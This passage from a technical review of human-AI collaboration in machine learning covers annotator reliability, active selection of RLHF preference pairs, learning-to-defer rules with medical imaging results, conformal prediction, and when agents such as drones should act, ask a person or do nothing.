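The Dawid-Skene model still assumes that annotators make errors independently, and that each annotator has the same error rate on easy and hard examples with the same true label. Herde and colleagues review later models that let accuracy vary between examples, but even these usually assume that each example has one true label. If a minority of annotators recognises a slur that the rest miss, the Dawid-Skene model may classify the minority as unreliable and give their answers less weight.

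### Choosing the person as well as the example

Proactive learning, Donmez and Carbonell's approach, chooses who will answer as well as which example to send, and it allows for annotators who are wrong, decline to answer or charge different amounts. According to Herde and colleagues, it estimates what an annotator knows by grouping similar examples into clusters, sending the annotator the examples nearest the centres, and asking for confidence scores along with the labels. It assumes that someone who is confident about the central example will be confident about the rest of the cluster. On several datasets, choosing among multiple oracles usually worked better than relying on a single imperfect one.

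One way to combine the two choices is to multiply an example's usefulness by the annotator's chance of labelling it correctly. Suppose a claim about medical statistics has a usefulness of 0.9, but the only available crowd worker would label it correctly 55% of the time. A sports claim has a usefulness of 0.7, and the same worker would label it correctly 90% of the time. The products are 0.50 and 0.63, so the sports claim is labelled first. If a statistician with 95% accuracy becomes available, the medical claim's product rises to 0.86 and it is labelled first instead.

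A program that picks the example before the person could have sent the medical claim to someone whose answers were little better than chance. But choosing both together requires an accuracy estimate for every pair of person and example. If those estimates are poor, the program may pick the wrong examples as well as the wrong people.

A team might also combine a cheap labeller with an expert. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* shows that this can reduce the number of expert labels if the cheap labeller agrees with the expert on a constant fraction of the examples near the decision boundary. A cheap labeller who is accurate only on easy examples may therefore save very few expert labels, even if their average accuracy is high.

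### What a label really costs

Active learning papers usually measure annotation effort by the number of labels, although employers usually pay annotators for their time. Settles reports an analysis of four datasets with measured annotation times. In some subject areas, annotation time varied considerably between examples, and active learning that ignored this could do no better than random selection. The time also depended on the annotator and included pauses unrelated to the example.

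In some areas, a model could predict annotation times accurately after seeing only a few examples. It used simple features of each example and did significantly better than assuming that annotation time is proportional to document length.

Using predicted annotation times to choose examples was harder than predicting them. One rule is to divide an example's usefulness by its expected annotation time, so a sentence with a usefulness of 0.6 that takes one minute would rank above a sentence with 0.9 that takes three. According to Settles, this rule helped when annotators marked parts of speech but not when they extracted information from text. One possible reason is that the texts that took longest to annotate were also the most useful for training the model.

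Needing fewer labels can fail to save time if each label takes longer. Jain and colleagues' raters took about three-quarters longer on the sentences where the model was less sure. If every label took that much longer, a strategy that needed 40% fewer labels would take slightly more working time than random labelling. This may be too pessimistic, because those raters usually had model output to read as well.

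Crowdsourcing platforms often hide these differences from the organisation by paying a fixed amount per query. Workers aren't paid for the extra time that hard examples take, so they have a reason to rush the borderline cases. Higher pay can help. Herde and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing study in which raising the payment from 10 to 25 cents per query improved quality, but they caution that expensive annotators aren't always more accurate.

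### How people react to constant questions

An oracle can answer the five-hundredth query as well as the first. Herde and colleagues list tiredness, boredom and annoyance at a constant stream of similar questions among the influences on human annotators. People also improve with practice, so their accuracy may rise for a while and then fall. Some of the models that Herde and colleagues review therefore re-estimate each person's accuracy as labelling goes on. Other systems let people answer "uncertain" so that they don't have to guess, but people will probably use this option most on borderline examples, so the model gets the fewest labels for the examples its query strategy is most likely to select.

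Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, studied how people respond to a robot that asks questions while they teach it. They compared a passive robot with three versions that asked questions. One waited for certain conditions before asking, and another asked only when the teacher invited a question. All three reached higher accuracy than the passive robot and needed fewer labelled examples. People also found a robot that asked questions more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach.

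However, constant questions from the robot made the interaction unpleasant, and the researchers suggested letting the teacher decide when to take a question. The model then has less control over when it asks, but it can still choose which example to ask about. The result comes from people teaching a robot face to face, so it may not apply to paid workers who label thousands of sentences on a screen.

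To reduce the work, annotation tools often fill in the model's label for the person to confirm or correct. Settles describes this approach for parsing sentences and extracting information, where a single example can need many labels. Filling in labels reduces the number of actions, but it may anchor people on the suggested answer, so that they adjust it too little or accept it unchanged. The risk is greatest under uncertainty sampling, because the person receives the examples on which the model's suggestion is least reliable.

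Rastogi and colleagues tested assisted decisions, not labelling. If the rate they found for people in a hurry roughly held for labelling, annotators would approve about half of the model's wrong labels, which would then go back into its training data. Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model would make this worse if every annotator saw the same suggestion, because both would treat the shared error as independent agreement. A team can check for anchoring by hiding the model's suggestion on a random share of examples and comparing those answers with the rest.

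### What people can offer besides labels

People often know why an example belongs to a class, but a query for its label doesn't let them explain. Herde and colleagues describe several other kinds of question. A region query asks about a whole group at once, for example what share of low-income applicants under 25 repaid their loans. An annotator can also give a probability, rule out one class, or explain their answer.

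Settles describes work by Raghavan and colleagues (2006) in which the learner could query individual words as well as whole documents. If a person says that "goalie" indicates hockey, the answer applies to every document that contains the word. Mixing the two kinds of query was very effective for text classification, and people often found words much easier to label than documents.

When people ask the questions, they rarely ask for labels. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish label queries ("Is this right?"), requests for a demonstration, and feature queries ("Does the angle matter?"). They had volunteers play a robot learning a simple task. About 82% of the volunteers' questions were feature queries, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. This shows what people like to ask, which may not be what they find easiest to answer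 or what helps a model most.

In a comparison query, a person sees two examples and says how they relate. Deciding whether two images show the same kind of animal, for instance, is often easier than choosing the right species from a long list. Developers of language models use a similar query when they ask which of two responses is better.

### Choosing which model outputs to compare

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of model outputs. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952, which Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, give as

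P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward for a response to a given prompt. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A response with a reward 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one with a reward 3 points higher wins 95% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Researchers have actively selected these comparisons almost since the method began. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same human choices and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, a form of query by committee. They considered this way of choosing pairs crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

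Recent papers disagree about which pairs of responses are best to ask people about. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. The Bradley-Terry formula supports this. If p is the chance that one response wins, an answer carries p(1 − p) units of information about the reward difference, which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a difference of 3 points.

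Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from active selection by doing nearly the opposite, choosing pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in quality. They generated the responses with 30 language models and tested two selection methods. One draws two plausible sets of rewards at random, then picks the best response under the first set and the worst under the second. The second method picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other.

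Language models trained on the wide-gap pairs improved by 0.127 and 0.120, averaged over four benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. Models trained on random pairs improved by 0.046, and those trained on pairs with the most uncertain outcome by only 0.016. Models also did better with 5,000 to 10,000 wide-gap pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to wide-gap pairs giving a clearer training signal than pairs of similarly strong answers.

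Part of the disagreement may come from different goals. The argument for near-ties is about estimating rewards with few queries, while Melikidze and colleagues found their largest gains in the language model that learned from the pairs. In their tests of reward models, the most uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones, and one of the two wide-gap methods did clearly better than both.

Their study also included a method that used no judge. It paired a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed the large model's response was better. This method gave the highest average on the four benchmarks, 0.137, but produced a much worse reward model than random pairs did.

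A language model supplied all the other preferences in this study by scoring each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The results therefore provide little evidence about human raters who are tired, careless or in disagreement with one another. Wide gaps could have a further advantage with people, who are most likely to contradict each other and themselves when comparing near-ties.

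*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports much less encouraging results with human preferences than with a synthetic oracle. The oracle, used in the main experiments, always prefers the sequence of actions with the higher total reward. On most of those tasks, the paper's active method needed no more comparisons than the other methods. With preferences from crowd workers, no method predicted the preferences well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. Success with an oracle may therefore not carry over to people, though the experiment can't show whether careless answers, different values or something else caused the poor results.

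### Do all raters share the same values and error rate?

The standard Bradley-Terry model has one reward function and treats every rater as equally consistent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind RLHF, notes that raters differ in reliability. A simple extension multiplies the difference in reward between two responses by a reliability score for each rater. A rater with a score of 0 chooses at random, while one with a high score almost always picks the response with the higher reward.

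Raters who hold different values pose a separate problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and each group's reward is 2 points higher for the kind it prefers. Each rater then picks their preferred answer 88% of the time. Across both groups, the short answer wins 58% of comparisons, so a single reward function scores it only about 0.3 points higher. That small gap would make raters look nearly indifferent, although each has a clear preference. A strategy that selects near-ties would keep sending such pairs to raters.

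The same 58% could come from raters who all slightly prefer the short answer but choose carelessly. Adding more raters who each answer once won't separate the two explanations, because the overall percentage is the same in both cases. Asking the same raters again can distinguish the two. If the answers are independent, raters with firm but opposing preferences will repeat their choice 79% of the time, and careless raters 51%. A program that never shows a rater the same pair twice can't collect this evidence.

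Careless raters should count for less, but reducing the weight of a consistent minority would remove its values from the reward model. The RLHF review describes methods that choose the rater along with the comparison, much as proactive learning does. One uses a "D-optimal" criterion to pick conversations and annotators together, which aims to reduce the overall uncertainty in the reward model's parameters as much as possible. Such a method can send hard comparisons to the most informative raters. But if it still fits one reward function to everyone, it will only estimate the average of the two groups more precisely.

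## When should a model hand a case to a person?

Deferring a case to a person is useful only if the person is more likely than the model to get it right. The best cases to defer aren't always the ones that would be selected by an active learner, which chooses cases whose labels should improve the model.

### Deferring below a confidence threshold

The simplest rule is to defer to a person whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, and its theory goes back to work by Chow in 1970. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a deferral always has a loss of c. If a calibrated model has confidence p, letting it decide has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it should decide when p is at least 1 − c. If a deferral is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 80%.

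Raising the threshold lowers coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides, and usually lowers the model's error rate on those cases. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the threshold of 62% gave 85% coverage and cut the model's error rate from 12.3% on all the sentences to 7.6% on the ones it kept. The whole system's error rate fell by less because people got some of the sentences the model handed to them wrong.

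A much higher threshold would have lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues found that deferral beat the model alone only at thresholds below 74%. Sending people every sentence gave 80.6% accuracy, even with a majority vote. The team chose 62% because accuracy on these same sentences was highest around that threshold, so the gain on new sentences would probably be slightly smaller.

When a model is accurate, deferral can save people a lot of work. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used it on wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. Motion triggers the cameras, and about seven in ten images contain no animal. The team's rule deferred the roughly 1% of images whose score for containing an animal fell between two thresholds. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. The team estimated that people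 would review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302.

### Comparing the model with the person

A confidence threshold does not account for how well the person receiving the case will judge it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor misses even more of them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proposes learning to defer, which trains the model and the deferral rule to make the final decisions as good as possible, whether the model or the person makes them.

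Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the whole system as the average over all cases of

(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y}.

Here h(x) is the model's label for case x, m is the person's label and y is the correct label. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so a case counts as an error only if whoever decides it gets it wrong. Madras and colleagues use a similar loss based on probabilities. They prove that selective prediction is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every x.

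The rule that minimises this error rate defers when

P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y | x) over all labels.

In words, the case goes to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of cases. In group X, the model is right 70% of the time and the person 60%. In group Y, the model is right 85% of the time and the person 95%.

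| Who decides | Accuracy in X | Accuracy in Y | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 70% | 85% | 77.5% |
| Person decides everything | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Model defers X | 60% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Model defers Y | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |

No confidence threshold can reach 82.5% here, even with perfect calibration. A threshold below 70% defers nothing, one between 70% and 85% defers group X, and one above 85% defers everything. At best, a threshold does as well as the model or the person working alone.

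Deferring also takes the person's time, so *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed penalty, β, to the loss from the person's errors. If errors by the model and the person count equally, the rule should defer only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than β. With a penalty of 0.12, the rule should no longer defer group Y, where the person's advantage is 10 percentage points.

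### Training the model and the deferral rule together

Training can't easily minimise the error count directly, because a small change to a model's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no hint about which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss. They give the model one extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels, and make all the outputs add up to 1. For a case with the right label y, the loss is

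−log q(y) − 1{m = y} × log q(defer),

where q is the model's output. The first term rewards the model for choosing the right label. The second rewards deferral, but only on training cases the person got right.

They prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it gives the optimal deferral rule if the model is flexible enough to represent that rule. At the minimum, each label's output is its probability divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and the "defer" output is P(m = y | x) divided by the same number. The model chooses the largest output. For a case in group Y with two possible labels, the outputs are 0.44 and 0.08 for the labels and 0.49 for deferral, so the model defers. In group X, the label outputs are 0.44 and 0.19 and the deferral output is 0.38, so the model decides the case itself.

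A team could instead train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person is right, then compare the two models' confidence. In theory, this also leads to the optimal rule. But the first model uses some of its limited capacity on cases the person will handle anyway. In 200 simulated tests with simple linear models, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the two models separately.

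Joint training had a smaller advantage over separate training with more capable models and plenty of data. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the simulated expert knew some classes perfectly and guessed the rest. When the expert knew five classes and there were 2,000 training images, joint training gave 70.1% accuracy and separate training gave 62.3%. With the full 50,000 images, the average advantage was 1 percentage point.

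Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an average human annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time, by drawing from real people's labels for the same kind of photographs. Joint training with deferral reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for separate training. However, the jointly trained system deferred 48% of images and the other only 21%, so some of the gain came from using more human labour. A model that specialises by relying on a person for certain cases may also do badly on those cases when that person is away.

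Deferral can raise accuracy and also reduce the number of cases people see. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to learning to defer. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, their method deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%. Both methods scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms.

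Combining a model with a fair expert can produce an unfair system. Mozannar and Sontag tested the separate-training method on tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language. They compared the false positive rate, which is how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged, for tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The two rates differed by 0.226 for the model alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, and 0.449 for the model and expert combined. A team therefore has to measure bias in the final decisions. Madras and colleagues add a penalty for this bias to the loss of the whole system.

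### Deferral in medical imaging

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic model, because regulators may require a fixed version and manufacturers may not share their training data. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a separate program that leaves the model unchanged and uses only its confidence score to decide whether to defer to clinicians. CoDoC learns from past cases that include the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates whether the model or the clinicians do better at each score, then smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases have less influence. In principle, it can defer cases with 85% confidence to clinicians and leave cases with 70% to the model, as the two-group example requires.

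The team tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each mammogram in England, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system clears.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
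| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with deferral to these readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with deferral to these readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, the programme would recall 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and human readings per case would fall from 2.1 to 0.7. The setting for sensitivity finds more cancers but gives about 10 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior" because their margin allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points. That margin seems generous for screening, since a 5-point drop from 96.1% would more than double the false alarms.

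In a separate American dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half as many readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one missed cancer would change sensitivity by about 3 percentage points.

The results for tuberculosis were less consistent. The team used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of them for testing, and five commercial AI systems that decided who needed a laboratory test. Deferral to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5 points for three of the systems, but the radiologist had to read X-rays for roughly one in every three or four people. Deferral didn't improve the two most accurate systems.

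To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues removed CoDoC's usual limits. They let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of confidence and trained it on the test cases themselves, which would normally invalidate the results. It still gained almost nothing with the two best systems, so no rule based on those confidence scores alone could have helped much, although a rule that also used the image might have. A hospital could run the same test on past cases at little expense before paying for radiologists to handle deferrals.

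Recent studies also disagree about how much deferral helps. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, published in 2025, reports a system for judging liver scarring that needed radiologists for 73.7% to 92% fewer assessments. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early scarring, a difference that makes deferral worthwhile. But Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found less benefit when they routed judgements on AI outputs in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The best rule for each of 260 configurations still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

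### Several experts and limited hours

With several experts, the rule can subtract a penalty for asking each expert from that expert's chance of being right, then give the case to whichever expert or model scores highest. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right about a scan. A general radiologist has an 85% chance and a penalty of 0.02, so 50 requests count as much as one error. A specialist has a 95% chance but a penalty of 0.17. The model scores 0.80, the general radiologist 0.83 and the specialist 0.78, so the general radiologist gets the scan.

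Choosing among experts requires an estimate of each expert's accuracy on every kind of case. The available experts may also change from day to day, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 on handling gaps in the experts' past answers, controlling their workloads, and deferring to the best few experts instead of one. Asking several experts helps most when their errors are independent, as with majority voting among annotators.

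Experts also have limited time, so Bondi and colleagues maximise accuracy under a cap on the share of cases deferred. If a team knows how likely the person and the model each are to be right on each case, it can rank the cases by how much the person would improve on the model and defer from the top until the person's time runs out. Suppose the person in the two-group example can take 20 of every 100 cases. Taking all 20 from group Y raises accuracy from 77.5% to 79.5%. Deferring the 20 cases where the model is least confident would take them from group X and lower accuracy to 75.5%.

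A cap on the average number of deferred cases doesn't prevent busy days. If each of 100 daily cases has an independent 20% chance of deferral, the person will receive 25 or more on about one day in eight. Some cases then have to wait, or the person has to hurry, which may reduce their accuracy.

Moving a model to a new place can raise the number of deferrals for a long time. When CoDoC deferred English mammograms to a single reader, it needed 0.15 to 0.34 readings per case, depending on the setting. It needed about 0.5 readings per case at an American screening centre whose patients were not in the diagnostic model's training data. Deferring more cases is sensible when the model is less accurate, but the hospital has to find the extra radiologist hours just as it introduces the system.

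### Using conformal prediction to ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. A system can act by itself when the set contains one label and ask a person when it contains several or none. To build sets that contain the right label at least 90% of the time, a team would:

1. Collect examples with trusted labels that the model hasn't trained on, say 99 of them.
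2. Score each example as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. In general, for n examples and a permitted miss rate of α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new case, keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.75, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 25%. A sentence with probabilities of 0.90 for accurate, 0.06 for inaccurate and 0.04 for unverifiable has only one label in its set, so the model decides. A sentence with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for the same labels has two in its set, so the person can focus on choosing between them.

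The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any position among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. If the source changes, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, the guarantee no longer holds.

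The 90% applies to all cases together, so the error rate can be higher than 10% among the cases the model decides itself. Suppose the model decides 60 of 100 cases and hands 40 to a person, and the right label is missing from 10 of the 100 sets. If the model decided all 10 of those cases, it is wrong on 10 of its 60, or 17%.

The guarantee also covers only whether the set contains the right label, so the final answer depends on the person's choice. In the two-group example, suppose there are two labels and the model's confidence is exactly 70% in group X and 85% in group Y. With plenty of examples, a 90% guarantee gives a cut-off of 0.70. The model then hands every case in group X to a person and none in group Y. The sets contain the right label in 92.5% of cases, but the person is right only 60% of the time in group X, so the final accuracy is 72.5%. A guarantee about the final answer would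 require a person who always picks the right label when the set contains it, much like the oracle in active learning.

### Should people delegate to the model instead?

With deferral, the model or a program attached to it decides which cases a person gets. People could instead choose which cases to delegate to the model. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, running experiments on classification tasks with an AI system that was more accurate than people. People and the AI system together did better than the system alone only when the system delegated to people.

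According to an earlier working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), people delegated badly because they misjudged their own abilities. The paper distinguishes this from reluctance to use AI because people aren't aware that they are misjudging. In the two-group example, someone who mistakenly thinks they are better at group X will keep it and delegate group Y, which gives 72.5%. Encouraging this person to trust the model more wouldn't help them choose the right cases to delegate.

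A model also needs a good estimate of its own ability, but a team can use past cases to measure and correct the model's confidence. Feedback might improve people's judgement about when to delegate as well.

### How people respond to a deferral

Most tests of deferral use answers that people gave before the system existed. The clinicians in Dvijotham and colleagues' study, for example, didn't know that a model would later pass them only certain cases. Bondi and colleagues tested whether people answer differently when they know that a model has deferred to them.

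In one study, researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that this message led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each image. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the deferral message.

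The prediction did harm because people tended to struggle with the same cases as the model. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When the model was wrong, people were close to guessing, and its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. People followed the prediction more often when they were unsure of their own answer. Deferred cases tend to be difficult for both people and the model, so showing the model's answer is particularly risky there.

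The experiment also shows that a person's overall accuracy can be misleading. Individual volunteers who had labelled the original Serengeti images were right 96.1% of the time on the set used to tune the deferral rule. The experiment used different people and a deliberately balanced selection of images, so its 58.4% accuracy isn't directly comparable, but it is far lower than a planner would expect from 96.1%.

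Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same message will work equally well on other tasks or with other people. They also tested two experts who worked with the Serengeti images. Both did better when told about the deferral, though the effects of the messages varied somewhat.

### What a deferral rule must know about the person

The optimal rule depends on how accurate the person is on each kind of case, which a team usually has to estimate from past answers. If a person gets 60 of 100 cases in group X right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the team can barely rule out that the person is as accurate as the model. Halving the width of the interval takes about 400 answers in total, and the team needs a separate set of answers for each kind of case.

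Teams can reduce the number of answers they need from each person. In their test with the simulated annotator, Mozannar and Sontag had its answers for only 5,000 photographs. They trained a model on those answers to predict when the annotator would be wrong, then used the model's predictions for 50,000 more photographs. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, because people often make similar errors. Dvijotham and colleagues' results support this for mammograms from England, where CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose past answers it hadn't learned from.

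Pooling works less well when a person knows something that their colleagues don't. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may outperform both the model and the average doctor on that patient's scan. The deferral rule can take this into account only if something in its input predicts when the doctor's extra knowledge will matter.

Estimates also go out of date, and deferral makes this harder to notice. Suppose the model handles group X, and practice on other cases raises the person's accuracy on X from 60% to 75%. Deferring both groups to the person would now raise overall accuracy from 82.5% to 85%. But the person no longer answers any cases in group X, so the team has no evidence of the improvement. Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues did become more accurate with practice.

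A team can avoid this by sending the person a small random share of the cases the model would normally keep, and using those answers only to update the estimates. These checks take some of the person's limited time. They should look like ordinary deferrals, because Bondi and colleagues' results suggest that people may answer differently when they think a model has found a case difficult.

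## How do human-agent collectives form teams and share control?

A deferral rule divides cases between a model and people whose abilities the team has already measured. After an earthquake, nobody has a list of such people. Volunteers arrive, rescue workers tire, drones run out of power, and a collapsed bridge can make a recent plan unworkable. *Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014) proposed organising work under such conditions through changing groups of people and agents, where the agents can be programs or robots such as drones.

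### A disaster response from start to finish

Jennings and colleagues explain the idea through an imagined disaster response:

1. Responders and local volunteers register their availability, their equipment and the tasks they would like, such as checking whether a district has running water.
2. A person or a software agent proposes a plan that puts people, drones and supplies into teams. Several members may propose plans at once.
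3. Members accept the plan or ask for changes. One might add a stop on the way to a search area, while another might point out that the plan omits an urgent task. The agents replan after each request until the members agree.
4. The teams start work. Drones may photograph an area without disturbing anyone until they finish. A drone in difficulty in a tight space can ask a person for help, and one that finds something important can interrupt the responders or send its pictures to an online crowd.
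5. People and agents replan when tasks, members or priorities change. Old teams disband and their members join new ones.

Control can shift from people to agents and back. As the effort grows to hundreds of responders, coordinators may leave more of the planning to agents. They may take it back when the agents wrongly estimate how tired people are or how difficult a dig will be.

The scenario involves four research problems:

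- Flexible autonomy requires a way to decide when an agent should act alone and when a person should guide or overrule it.
- Agile teaming means forming teams quickly among members who may know little about one another, then breaking them up again.
- Incentive engineering means designing rewards so that members benefit from doing what helps the collective.
- An accountable information infrastructure records where information came from and who, or what, acted on it.

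### Which assumptions the design drops, and which it keeps

Jennings and colleagues argue that earlier systems made assumptions that would not hold in such a collective:

| Earlier assumption | Why it could fail after a disaster |
|---|---|
| Authority is fixed between people and agents | A drone may work alone for an hour, then need a person to steer it |
| The same skilled volunteers are always there | Helpers arrive untrained, leave early or become exhausted |
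| People help out of goodwill | Some want payment, and some will only work on their own street |
| People calculate their best move and value rewards in a simple, linear way | A second payment may matter less than the first, or less than a neighbour's thanks |
| Records of who did what are complete and exact | Someone digging through rubble does not log every step |

They note one exception, Amazon Mechanical Turk, where software can post small tasks and pay a large pool of people to complete them.

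Their own scenario still makes demands on people. Volunteers have to describe their skills honestly. Members have to keep reading revised plans until they agree, and the scenario has no deadline or way to break a deadlock. Coordinators have to notice when agents plan badly, but may have little time to check when they have hundreds of responders. As Fitts and colleagues warned about air traffic control, someone who has not followed events can't take over sensibly in an emergency.

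A drone can request help only if its software detects a problem, and the software may miss one when a damaged building looks unlike anything in the training data.

One of the proposed rewards could also discourage useful reports. Volunteers would gain reputation when they agreed with professional responders about how urgent a task was. Suppose a resident knows that someone sleeps in a building that looks like an empty warehouse. Reporting the building as urgent could lower the resident's reputation unless a professional went inside to check.

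### When should an agent act, ask or do nothing?

An agent with flexible autonomy needs a rule for when to involve a person. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives one for a single agent and a single user. Its example is LookOut, a program that reads the emails a user opens in Microsoft Outlook and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something. LookOut can then open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

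The same rule can apply to a drone that might leave its search route to inspect a damaged house. Suppose a detour that the responders want is worth +10, an unwanted one −20 and no detour 0. A question costs 2 because it interrupts someone. If the person always answers correctly, the drone makes the detour after a yes and stays on its route after a no. Where p is the probability that the responders want the detour, the expected utilities are:

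- doing nothing: 0
- acting: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- asking: 10p − 2

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 2 is above 0, which means p is above 0.2. Asking is better than acting when 10p − 2 is above 30p − 20, which means p is below 0.9. The drone should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when p is above 0.9.

| Probability that the detour is wanted | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
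|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −17 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −5 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | Act |

If the operator is busy guiding a rescue, a question might lower the payoff by 6. The drone should then ask only when p is between 0.6 and 0.7. More generally, if a question lowers these payoffs by c, the range runs from c/10 to 1 − c/20 and disappears when c reaches about 6.7. Above that, the drone should never ask, but act if p is above two-thirds and otherwise stay on its route.

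The drone's autonomy therefore depends on how busy the person is as well as how capable the drone is. At a probability of 0.5, the drone should ask an idle operator but leave a busy one alone. Horvitz adjusts LookOut's threshold for action in a similar way. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold should be higher. When the user is in a rush, failing to help may do more harm, so the threshold should be lower. Users can set the payoffs or the thresholds themselves.

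Mistaken answers shrink the range in which asking is worthwhile. Suppose a distracted operator answers wrongly 10% of the time, whether or not the detour is wanted. If asking the question itself lowers utility by 2, the expected utility of asking becomes 11p − 4, and the drone should ask when p is between about 0.36 and 0.84. Below that range, the risk of a mistaken yes is too high, and above it, the drone does better to act without asking than to risk a mistaken no.

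The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If the drone's software estimates a 95% chance that a detour is wanted when the true chance is 60%, the drone will act without asking. It will lose an average of 2 points each time, whereas asking an idle operator who answers correctly would gain an average of 4.

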